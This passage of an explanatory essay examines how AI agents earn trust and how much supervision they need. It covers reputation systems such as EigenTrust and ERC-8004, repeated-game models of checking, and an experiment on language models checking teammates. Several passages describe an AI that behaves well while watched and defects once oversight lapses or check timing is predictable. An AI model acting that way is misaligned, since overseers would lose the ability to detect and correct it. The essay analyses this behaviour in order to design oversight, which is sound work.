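Here p_i is peer i's share of the trust that the designers assign in advance, for example to the network's founders, and a is a constant below 1 that sets the weight of this trust. The peers repeat the calculation until the values stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

In an example with three peers, A, B and C, only A is trusted in advance and a is 0.2. A has a balance of 6 with B and 2 with C, so it rates B 0.75 and C 0.25. B has a positive balance only with A, so it gives A its whole rating. C divides its rating equally between A and B. The first row below shows the values the calculation settles on. For instance, C gets 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.53, or about 0.11. The other rows show what happens if one peer changes its rating.

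| Ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| C gives its whole rating to B | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| B gives its whole rating to C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

C's extra praise raises B's value by only 0.03 because C has little standing. B has more standing, so its praise triples C's value, even though C has not supplied any better files.

These values always add up to 1, so a purchasing agent could not compare them with a threshold such as 0.97. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two peers with the same value might both be excellent or both mediocre. A trustor can use the algorithm to choose between agents, but not to judge whether any of them is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

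Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks where good peers uploaded a fake by mistake 5% of the time. In one experiment, 40% of the peers were malicious, uploaded only fakes and praised one another. When peers chose their sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fakes. When they used EigenTrust, the share fell to about 10%, mostly from good peers' mistakes. This result depended on the peers trusted in advance, because without them mutual praise greatly raised the malicious peers' trust values.

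Malicious peers spread more fake files when they also supplied genuine ones. In a network of 20 malicious and 53 good peers, fakes peaked at 28% of all downloads, when half of the malicious peers' uploads were genuine. Malicious peers could also divide the work. Some, which Kamvar and colleagues call spies, uploaded only genuine files and used the reputation they gained to vouch for partners that uploaded only fakes. The group could then cause 5,000 fake downloads with about 400 genuine uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer mixed genuine files with fakes.

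The simulations are also relevant to Taddeo's rule of picking the agent with the best record. In a network of 20 good peers, that rule would eventually send one peer almost every request it could answer, and newcomers could never earn a record. Kamvar and colleagues instead had peers choose sources in proportion to their trust values, with a 10% chance of choosing a peer whose value was zero. This kept out fakes equally well. EigenTrust reduced the number of fake downloads, but in every simulation peers still checked each file and, if it was fake, tried other sources until they got a genuine one.

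### How much a clean record guarantees

If an agent fails with probability f on each task, and the tasks are independent, its probability of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A record of 50 tasks without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

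The beta estimate for the same record is 0.981, which implies a failure rate of 1.9%. This estimate is an average over the plausible rates, while 3/n is a cautious upper limit on the failure rate. For 95% confidence, a purchasing agent would need about 135 payments without a failure before it left low-stakes payments unsupervised, and about 13,500 for high-stakes ones.

A clean record is less informative when a trustor finds it by searching a large register for the best one. Suppose that 1,000 payment agents each fail 6% of the time. After 50 payments each, about 45 of them will have had no failures, by luck. A trustor that searches for clean records will find these 45, and they will go on failing 6% of the time.

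Small failure rates also add up. An agent that succeeds in 99% of tasks has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 in a row without a failure. If the tasks are separate payments, one or two will usually be wrong, but if they are steps in a single job and each depends on the one before, the job fails 63% of the time. To complete all 100 steps with 95% probability, the agent can fail only about once in 1,950 steps, and establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 trials without a failure.

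### Collusion, new names and a large final fraud

All these calculations assume that the ratings are honest. *The Beta Reputation System* describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Ratings can also mislead without fraud. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (2002) cites a study by Resnick and colleagues which found that eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also closely correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and took revenge.

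Weighting ratings by the rater's reputation makes collusion harder, as long as some raters are known to be honest from the start. It does little against spies, whose own work is faultless. Agents could also falsify their own scores. In EigenTrust, several other peers calculate each peer's trust value and settle disagreements by majority vote, but a group controlling more than 40% of the network could influence the result.

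An agent with a bad record can often discard it by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem with players who meet in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. When names are permanent and players stay long enough, all of them can cooperate, because a cheater's next partner will punish it. When players can change names freely and everyone trusts newcomers, a cheater can collect 2, change its name and collect 2 again.

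Veterans can prevent this by cheating newcomers until they have "paid their dues". Under this arrangement, a player that cheats a veteran gains 1 but loses 2 at its next meeting with a veteran, where it gets −1 instead of 1. Veterans cheat honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick prove that, if players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large group can achieve significantly more cooperation than this one. For a payment agent, the dues might be a period of supervised work. This would also burden the trustor, which would have to supervise many newcomers that were honest all along.

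Entry fees would let players trust newcomers at once, but the fees would exclude players who expect to gain little. Friedman and Resnick also propose anonymous identifiers that a person can obtain only once for each community, so an expelled cheat could not come back under another name. For software, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can start any number of agents.

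When names are easy to create, one operator can also pose as many independent participants, which is called a Sybil attack. In EigenTrust, an attacker could create thousands of new peers, use each one for a single fake upload and then discard it. These peers would also crowd out honest newcomers, because both compete for the 10% of choices that go to peers without standing. Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring new peers to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot solve. A registry for software agents could hardly use that test, because it would exclude the agents the registry is meant for.

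The painting fraud also shows how an agent can behave well on small tasks in order to cheat on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable transactions. Suppose a payment agent has made 99 correct payments of 10 each and now asks to handle one of 9,990. If all payments count equally, its estimate is 100/101, or 0.99. If a payment of 9,990 has a weight of 1 and smaller ones count in proportion, the 99 payments have a total weight of only 0.099. The estimate is then 1.099/2.099, or 0.52, hardly better than a stranger's. With this weighting, however, an agent can only earn a record for large payments once somebody has entrusted it with one.

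No weighting helps much if the agent cheats rarely but does great damage each time. Kamvar and colleagues describe a peer that sends a virus once per hundred requests, and say EigenTrust does not address this threat.

### ERC-8004, a registry in current use

The draft standard *ERC-8004* describes three registries for AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings, and the validation registry is meant to store independent checks of the agent's work, such as running the task again. Under the draft, tasks with higher stakes need stronger evidence, so client ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis.

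The first two registries went into use on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May. They found no validation registry in operation, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also describes that part of the system as not yet meaningfully populated. The most demanding form of evidence was therefore missing. The table shows what Xiong and colleagues found in the other two registries.

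| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
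| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of raters whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This evidence is indirect, since unrelated people might share a source, such as a currency exchange. But in the largest groups, raters also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like an automated campaign than like customers reviewing their purchases. The coordinated ratings did not always raise scores. Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

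The scores would be hard to use even if every rater were honest. The registry accepts almost any number under any label, so the scores include ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars. Even under the single label "review", some raters used a scale up to 5 and others a scale up to 100. The registry's summary function returns a plain average, which one extreme rating can move to any level. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

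Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but false praise would remain cheap. To raise an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target of T, an attacker needs n(T − m)/(100 − T) ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings and an average of 80 would need ten more ratings, all of 100, to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one. On Base, that rating would cost $0.0027, while the median agent there had received about 70 cents in payments, about 259 times as much.

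Xiong and colleagues don't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score. ERC-8004's designers acknowledge in the Ethereum draft that "Sybil attacks are still possible" and leave it to others to build systems that assess the raters. The draft required an agent to authorise each client's rating in advance, which might have let a dishonest agent turn away critics. In the version that went into use, any account can rate an agent except those belonging to the agent's owner or operator, but an owner can avoid that rule by opening another account.

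A system like EigenTrust could assess the raters, but it needs some participants whom everyone trusts from the start, and a registry open to anyone has no obvious candidates. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a limit on each rater's influence, and a median, which an attacker can control only by corrupting about half the ratings. They also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. That would exclude most current ratings, but an operator could still pay its own agent from a second account, losing only the transaction fee. They also recommend grouping accounts by their source of funds, which would make this harder.

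### Updated agents and copies of one model

Ratings under ERC-8004 are attached to an agent's identification number. They remain if the owner sells the number or edits the file that describes the agent. The agent's software can also change while the file stays the same. Ethereum's example file lists version numbers for communication protocols but not for the model that does the work, and the draft standard says the registry cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Someone could buy a well-rated payment agent, install a cheaper model, and keep the old ratings.

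*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and its past behaviour. A trustor could then see that most of a record belonged to an earlier version, but would still have to decide how much weight to give the earlier results. If every update started a new record, a payment agent that made 1,000 payments a month and was updated monthly could never accumulate the 13,500 payments that high-stakes work requires. Keeping the full record after each update would let a faulty version start with the reputation of a good one. The trustor could compromise by giving earlier results less weight, but the right weight depends on how much the update changed, which perhaps only the operator knows.

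Copies of one model create the opposite difficulty, because many names can stand for the same software. If 50 copies of a payment agent all process the same invoice in the same way, their 50 successes amount to a single trial, which would leave room for a failure rate of up to 95%. The same problem weakens checks by a second agent. If two independent agents each misread one account number in 100, both will misread the same one only once in 10,000. If they are copies that misread the same numbers, both will be wrong once in 100, and the second agent will catch none of the first one's errors.

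Pooling the records of copies of the same model would sometimes help. If a thousand copies each made one payment a day, on invoices of many different kinds, they would have 14,000 results after two weeks, enough to judge the model for high-stakes payments. A registry that keeps a separate record for each name loses this advantage. It can also hide a fault, because when one copy fails on a new kind of invoice, the other 999 keep their clean records even though they would fail on it too.

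## A repeated game in which one player stops checking the other

A shared record helps a trustor choose among strangers, but somebody has to check each piece of work before rating it. Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly can keep their own records, and each then has to decide how long to keep spending effort on checks. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2021) models this decision as a repeated game. The trusting player checks its partner in every round until the partner has cooperated often enough, and only occasionally after that. Perret and colleagues extended the model in 2026 to other games and to players that make mistakes.

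The 2026 paper cites Taddeo's view that more trust means less effort spent on supervision. It measures trust in a population by the share of players whose strategies reduce monitoring once a partner has behaved well. Economists have often measured trust by cooperation instead, for example by how much money a player hands to a stranger. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses trust with one of its effects, since a player can cooperate while checking every move its partner makes.

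### The game and the five strategies

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a purchasing agent and a seller's agent trade every week. The seller can send genuine goods or fakes, and the buyer can make a valid payment or one that later bounces. By default, Han and colleagues use the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's game. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate (R) and 0 if both defect (P). If only one defects, the defector gets 2 (T) and the other player gets −1 (S).

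In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, getting 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Yet both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player that defects today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. In the model, each round is followed by another with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.98 gives an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.98), or 50 rounds.

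A player has to pay to find out what its partner did, as the buyer does when it examines a parcel for fakes. Each check costs 0.25, a quarter of what a round of mutual cooperation brings. The players use five strategies:

- The unconditional cooperator always cooperates and never checks.
- The unconditional defector always defects and never checks.
- Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so it has to check every round.
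- The trusting cooperator plays Tit-for-Tat until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by the trust threshold, which is 3. It then cooperates and checks each round only with probability p. If it finds a defection, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the game.
- The exploiter also starts with Tit-for-Tat, but defects in every round once the threshold is reached.

Here p is the chance of a check, whereas in the earlier rule about supervision it was the chance of success. These are result checks, since they reveal a defection only after the damage is done. The earlier rule would give them no value because they repair nothing. They are useful only because they change what happens in later rounds.

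### What the checks cost and what they prevent

The payoffs below are calculations from the published formulas at the default settings, not figures that the papers report. With r for the number of rounds and θ for the threshold, each of two trusting cooperators makes

θ + p(r − θ) checks.

At p = 0.25, each player makes an average of 3 + 0.25 × 47 = 14.75 checks in 50 rounds, about 70% fewer than a Tit-for-Tat player, and earns 1 − 0.25 × 14.75 ÷ 50, or about 0.926 per round. Two Tit-for-Tat players also cooperate throughout, but each earns only 0.75 per round because they check every time.

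An exploiter that meets a trusting cooperator is certain to profit in the first round after the threshold. It profits in the next round only if its partner did not check, which has probability 1 − p, and in the one after that with probability (1 − p)². Adding these up gives the average number of rounds in which it profits:

E = [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] ÷ p.

Its payoff per round is then

[θ(R − ε) + E × T] ÷ r,

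where ε is the cost of a check. At p = 0.25, E is about 4 and the exploiter earns (2.25 + 8) ÷ 50, or 0.205. If the trusting cooperator never checks again, the exploiter profits in all 47 remaining rounds and earns 1.925.

| Chance of a check (p) | Checks by each of two trusting cooperators | Payoff of each | Rounds in which an exploiter profits | Exploiter's payoff | Payoff of its victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
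| 0 | 3 | 0.985 | 47 | 1.925 | −0.895 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.980 | 30.7 | 1.271 | −0.650 |
| 0.035 | 4.6 | 0.977 | 23.2 | 0.974 | −0.538 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 0.962 | 9.9 | 0.442 | −0.339 |
| 0.25 | 14.8 | 0.926 | 4 | 0.205 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.085 | −0.205 |

When trusting cooperators check with a probability near p = 0.035, or about once in 29 rounds, a lone exploiter earns no more from them than they earn from each other. The exploiter still cheats its victim in 23 rounds on average, so such rare checks give little protection. They work as a deterrent because once a check reveals a defection, the victim stops cooperating for the rest of the game.

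The formulas treat every game as lasting the average of 50 rounds. If the length varies at random, as the rules of the game imply, the exploiter stops gaining at a lower checking rate, about 0.021 or one check in 48 rounds. This is because cooperators benefit from the full length of an unusually long game, while an exploiter's gains end when its partner finds it out.

Much of the victim's loss comes from its own strategy. At p = 0.25, the victim loses 4 in total to the exploiter's defections. It then returns to Tit-for-Tat and loses another 10.75 on about 43 more checks of a partner that never cooperates again. A purchasing agent that could change sellers would avoid this second loss, but the players in the model cannot leave.

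### How a strategy spreads

The players do not work out the best strategy in advance. They belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy players who earn more. If player A has an average payoff of f_A and compares itself with player B, it copies B's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The constant β determines how much payoffs affect copying. At β = 0 copying is random, and at high values players almost always copy the more successful player. At the default of 0.1, copying is still close to random. A player earning 0.205 would copy one earning 0.926 with probability 0.518, and the more successful player would copy the less successful one with probability 0.482. Small differences like this add up over many comparisons.

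Occasionally a player tries a strategy that nobody else is using. Han and colleagues assume this happens so rarely that one strategy has usually taken over the whole population before the next attempt. The frequency they report for a strategy is the share of time that everyone uses it.

The published formulas also give the chance that a single exploiter takes over a population of trusting cooperators. A newcomer that earned the same as the others would take over once in 100 attempts. An exploiter takes over about once in 11 attempts if the cooperators never check after the threshold, once in 61 if they check with probability p = 0.04, and once in 770 if p = 0.25.

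The middle figure is surprising because at p = 0.04 a lone exploiter earns less than the trusting cooperators around it. But if the number of exploiters reaches 11 by chance, they start to earn more than the cooperators, because trusting cooperators lose heavily whenever they meet an exploiter, while two exploiters that meet roughly break even. At p = 0.25, this would take 71 exploiters. Protecting a population over the long run therefore takes more checks than deterring a single exploiter.

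Trusting cooperators can also be replaced by unconditional cooperators, which never check. An unconditional cooperator among them earns 1, because its partners cooperate and it never gives up any payoff to check. It takes over in about one of 71 attempts, more often than a newcomer with equal payoffs would. Once nobody checks, an exploiter earns 1.925 and an unconditional defector earns 2. As long as everyone is honest, each player gains by leaving the checking to others, and this makes dishonesty profitable again.

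### Checking costs, stakes and the length of the relationship

Han and colleagues varied the amount deducted from a player's payoff for each check from 0 to 1. With no deduction, both Tit-for-Tat and trusting cooperation did well. As the deduction grew, Tit-for-Tat became rare, and trusting cooperation was the most common strategy up to a deduction of about 0.3. It did better than Tit-for-Tat because it makes only 29.5% as many checks. At high deductions, most of the population defected unconditionally.

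They also compared the full model with one that had only Tit-for-Tat and the two unconditional strategies. Adding the trusting cooperator and the exploiter increased cooperation at every checking cost they examined. The increase was largest at high checking costs, because at low costs Tit-for-Tat already kept cooperation high.

To study the effect of the stakes, they multiplied the four payoffs by a factor between 0.1 and 1,000 and left the checking cost at 0.25. At a factor of 0.1, mutual cooperation brings each player 0.1 per round, less than the cost of one check. Two Tit-for-Tat players would each lose 0.15 per round, and two trusting cooperators would each gain less than 0.03. Unconditional defection was the most common strategy under these conditions.

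Trusting cooperation also did poorly when the stakes were very high and the relationship was short. With an average of 20 rounds and a factor of 1,000, exploiters were by far the most common and trusting cooperators almost disappeared. Players could also use Tit-for-Tat, which involves checking every round, but they would detect the first defection only after the loss. Han and colleagues argue that a short relationship has too few cooperative rounds to make up for that loss. In long enough relationships, trusting cooperation remained the most common strategy even when the stakes were high.

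This suggests that checking tasks afterwards is a poor safeguard when they are few and very valuable. The trustor then needs supervision that can prevent the damage, such as the bank's one-hour hold on transfers.

Han and colleagues call 1 ÷ p, the average number of rounds between checks, the player's trustfulness. When checks are free, it is best to check every round. When checks have a cost, trusting cooperation is most successful at an intermediate level of trustfulness. A player that checks too often loses too much of its payoff to checking, and one that checks too rarely takes too long to detect exploiters. When trustfulness was too high, Tit-for-Tat prevailed at low checking costs, exploiters at intermediate costs and unconditional defectors at high costs.

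Too much trust could even make the population less cooperative than it would have been without any trusting players. This happened when checking reduced a player's payoff only slightly and trusting cooperators rarely checked. Exploiters did well against them and spread, which lowered the payoff from cooperating for everyone. Without the two trust-based strategies, Tit-for-Tat players checked often enough to prevent this.

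People in a laboratory behave somewhat like the trusting cooperator. Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, had 152 people play a game in which a trustor could invest with a trustee, who then either shared the gain or kept it. Each pair played 12 rounds. One group of trustors learned automatically what the trustee had done, another could check for free, and the last could check only by paying a third of what they gained from a round of rewarded trust. The trustees knew that their partners could check but did not learn whether they had.

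Trustors who could check for free always did. Those who had to pay checked about half of the trustees' actions, often in the early rounds and rarely later. They were as willing to invest as the other groups, and the pairs earned as much in total after the cost of the checks, but more of the money went to the trustees. Saving on checks therefore did not clearly benefit the trustors, and the experiment was too short to show what would happen in a long relationship.

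Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust by how often someone declines to pay for a check on the other player. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar measure to language models.

### Mistakes and coordination games

In the original model, every defection is deliberate. Perret and colleagues added a small probability that a player does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes. For example, a seller's agent might send the wrong goods because of a software fault. Between two Tit-for-Tat players, one mistake provokes retaliation, which provokes more retaliation, and cooperation breaks down.

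Trusting cooperators overlook mistakes in the rounds they do not check. If each player makes a mistake in 2% of rounds, two Tit-for-Tat players have about a 15% chance of getting through the 47 rounds after the threshold without either noticing a mistake. The chance is about 62% for two trusting cooperators that check a quarter of the time.

As mistakes became more common, unconditional defection replaced some of the trusting cooperation, but trusting cooperation was still frequent when players made mistakes in 5% of rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, making trust-based strategies available increased cooperation most when the error rate was around 2% to 3%.

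Part of this advantage may be due to the choice of competitor. Tit-for-Tat handles mistakes unusually badly because it retaliates against every defection. Han and colleagues mention "generous" Tit-for-Tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, as an important alternative when players make mistakes, but neither paper includes it. A forgiving player could check every round and still avoid the cycle of retaliation. Each check would lower its payoff, though, so the trusting cooperator would still benefit from checking less often.

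Overlooking a mistake is also less attractive in delegation than in this game. The trusting cooperator benefits because overlooking a mistake avoids a long series of retaliations. A purchasing agent that discovers a wrong payment can ask for a correction without punishing anyone, so it usually gains from knowing about the mistake.

Perret and colleagues also examined games in which cheating is less tempting. In a Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating with it, but cooperating alone leads to a loss. For example, two companies whose agents could switch to a better invoice format each gain if both switch, and neither gains by letting the other switch alone. In a Snowdrift game, defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating with it, but a player facing a defector still does better to cooperate.

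Trusting cooperation was common in both games, but when players made no mistakes it added little to the overall level of cooperation, and almost nothing in the Stag Hunt. Players in the Stag Hunt need some protection while cooperation is getting started, and Tit-for-Tat provides it. Once most players cooperate, nobody can gain by cheating them, so unconditional cooperators don't need to check at all. With a checking cost of 0.25, unconditional cooperators accounted for nearly all the cooperation in the Stag Hunt.

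When players made mistakes, trust-based strategies increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt as well. The best checking rate depended on the game. When Perret and colleagues reduced p from 0.25 to 0.04, cooperation rose in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fall fits the calculation above, in which an exploiter at p = 0.04 is more likely to take over than a newcomer with equal payoffs.

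A trustor therefore needs to know what its trustee could gain by failing. A payment agent that gains nothing from a wrong payment is closer to a partner in a Stag Hunt. With such an agent, rare checks may be enough to guard against bad intentions but not against incompetence. If a faulty update makes the agent fail every time, a trustor that checks one payment in 25 will take 25 payments on average to notice.

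### What the model takes for granted

Han and colleagues assume that a player who pays enough for a check always learns the truth, but real checks can miss defections and raise false alarms. If each check detected only half of all defections, a trusting cooperator would need about twice as many checks to catch an exploiter as quickly. If 1% of checks on an honest partner raised a false alarm, a trusting cooperator that made 12 checks after the threshold would have about an 11% chance of losing trust in that partner.

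In both papers, trust never returns once it is lost. Perret and colleagues recognise that people rebuild trust, and that allowing this could increase cooperation in the long run but also help exploiters. They suggest that exploiters would not necessarily succeed, because exploiters would have to cooperate for a long time before cheating again.

This is less reassuring if an exploiter can regain trust and cheat again. Suppose a partner regains trust by cooperating for one round while the trustor retaliates, and then for three rounds of mutual cooperation. At p = 0.25, an exploiter who kept repeating this cycle would each time earn −1 in the round of retaliation, a total of 3 over the next three rounds, and 8 in about four rounds of cheating. That is 10 in about eight rounds, or 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for honest cooperation.

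Requiring a longer period of good behaviour would not solve the problem, because the exploiter earns 1 in each of those rounds, the same as an honest player. An honest player earns more than an exploiter only if the trustor checks more than half of all rounds. Low checking rates thus deter exploiters in the published model largely because a single discovered defection ends trust for good. A company that gives its suppliers second chances would have to check much more often.

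The threshold and the checking rate are also fixed. The exploiter has the same threshold as the trusting cooperator, so it knows when its partner will start checking less often. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust, since a real exploiter would have to spend resources to learn the threshold, and they advise trustors not to reveal it. But the exploiter does not know which rounds its partner will check. If it knew that checks came every fourth round, it could cooperate in that round and defect in the other three, earning 1.75 per round without ever being caught.

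*Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) models a similar problem between a human supervisor and a robot. When the robot cannot be trusted, the game has no equilibrium in which both sides stick to one fixed course of action. The paper therefore looks for the least burdensome mix of watching and not watching that still keeps the robot to safe plans. It warns that a robot might behave safely until the human stops watching, then break that trust when the stakes are high. In Han and colleagues' game, every round has the same stakes, so the exploiter has no reason to wait for a better opportunity.

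A trustor may also find it hard to keep checking at a fixed rate. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a principal, such as a foreign aid donor, that decides at every moment whether to inspect an agent's work. The principal cannot commit to inspections in advance and inspects only when it wants to know the result. When its trust is high, it approves everything without inspection, and the agent makes no effort. Trust gradually declines until the principal starts to inspect at random. If an inspection finds good work, trust is high again and the cycle repeats.

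Achim and Knoepfle note that the principal would be better off if it could commit to inspecting at a fixed rate. The agent would then always work. The trusting cooperator has this advantage because its strategy includes the checks. A software trustor might have it too, if its designer writes the checking rate into the program and nobody removes it when the checks keep finding nothing.

Achim and Knoepfle also find that making inspections easier can do harm. If the principal inspects too readily, the agent has less to gain from the relationship and may lose its reason to make an effort. Han and colleagues recommend making checks easier, for instance through more transparent systems, and this does help cooperation in their model. The results differ partly because Achim and Knoepfle's principal chooses how often to inspect, while the trusting cooperator in Han and colleagues' model checks at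 the same rate however easy checking is.

### Stopping checks altogether

A trustor that applies a threshold and then dispenses with supervision completely has p = 0. From the formulas, an exploiter then earns more from a trusting cooperator than two trusting cooperators earn from each other, and the difference per round is

(r − θ)(T − R) ÷ r.

With a threshold of 3, the difference is 0.94. Raising the threshold to 10 reduces it to 0.80, and at 40 it is still 0.20. It disappears only when the threshold equals the length of the relationship, so that the trustor never stops checking. In this game, no track record is long enough to make unsupervised reliance safe, because an exploiter can earn the same record as an honest player and loses nothing by doing so.

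This result assumes that the trustee could gain from defecting and can change its behaviour when supervision ends. Payment software that runs the same steps whether or not it is supervised does not meet these conditions, but Perret and colleagues think some AI systems might. They compare the exploiter to a system that appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once they no longer watch it closely. They suggest fitting the model's payoffs to experiments on controlling such systems to find out how much auditing would be needed.

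Giving up the last few checks saves little. At p = 0.035, a trusting cooperator makes 4.6 checks in 50 rounds, 91% fewer than Tit-for-Tat. Stopping completely after the threshold would save it another 1.6 checks, worth about 0.4 over the whole relationship, but would nearly double the payoff an exploiter could get, from 0.974 to 1.925 per round. A trustor that still checks occasionally can therefore get most of the saving that Taddeo attributes to trust, provided that the trustee cannot predict when it will check.

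## An experiment: six language models decide whether to check a teammate

The players in Han and colleagues' game follow prewritten strategies. Language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no trust threshold in their code, so researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether they check a partner less once it has proved reliable. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen reports such an experiment with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

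### The escape game

Four agents, A, B, C and D, have to escape from a room. Each gets its own arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form the password. The same language model runs A, B and C as separate agents. D is a script that gives a wrong answer in games Chen chooses in advance. The agents cannot see each other's puzzles or answers, only a public record of which agents endorse an answer to each puzzle.

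Every agent starts a game with four coins. In each round it can pass, check or volunteer. An agent that checks pays one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solves it for itself. An agent that volunteers submits a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape, and if it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one surviving agent at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and the others score nothing.

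A check can cost more than a coin, because an agent that checks cannot volunteer in the same round. Suppose all four agents are alive and nobody volunteers. An agent that has just paid for its first check has three coins left and a one-in-four chance of dying, so it loses another 0.75 coins on average.

Nobody tells the agents when D is wrong. They can infer it if an agent checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, because the public record then shows both answers. They may also suspect D when a volunteer dies.

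Models differ in how cautious they are with strangers, so Chen compares each model with itself. In the main experiment, the agents keep a running summary of earlier games. In the comparison games, they have no memory of earlier games, so D is always a stranger. Chen treats the difference in checks between the two sets of games as trust.

### Checks with a reliable teammate

The table gives the average number of checks per game for the three agents combined. In the last column, D answered wrongly in the first game and correctly in the next ten, and the average covers only those ten.

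| Model | Without memory | With a reliable D | Reduction | After one failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked far less when D was always right, while Gemini Flash hardly changed. The study is inconsistent about GPT-5.4-mini. In the main text, Chen describes its reduction in checking as small but statistically significant, but in an appendix he reports a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, so chance could explain the reduction. Chen ran only five series of games per model with a reliable D, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

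Most of the reduction came from fewer checks on the other agents, which were copies of the model itself. Multiplying GPT-5.1's checks by the share that went to D's puzzle gives about 0.20 checks of D per game without memory and 0.06 with a reliable D, a drop that accounts for about 6% of the model's total reduction. The same calculation gives about 4% for Gemini Pro, 23% for Sonnet and 29% for Opus. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which describes the team's routine more than D's record. The totals therefore measure trust in a team that has done well together, and are a poor guide to how far a model would trust one particular payment agent.

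Checking was also unusually reliable, because the puzzles used numbers of one or two digits and an agent that paid its coin to check could almost always find the right answer. Checking a legal contract or a large program may be as hard as writing it. Chen leaves open whether the results apply to more complex tasks.

### Early, late, clustered and scattered failures

Chen also ran ten series of eleven games for each of five patterns of failure. The next table shows the results for the two Claude models, excluding games in which D was wrong. An agent that spread its checks evenly over the four puzzles would use 25% of them on D's.

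| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

After a single failure by D in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro focused more of their checks on D. GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini Pro aimed 27.5%, compared with 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept checking the whole team about equally, including agents that had never made a mistake. In a larger system, one faulty agent could therefore lead to extra checks on every other agent. After two failures in a row at the start, however, more than half of Opus and Sonnet's checks went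 to D.

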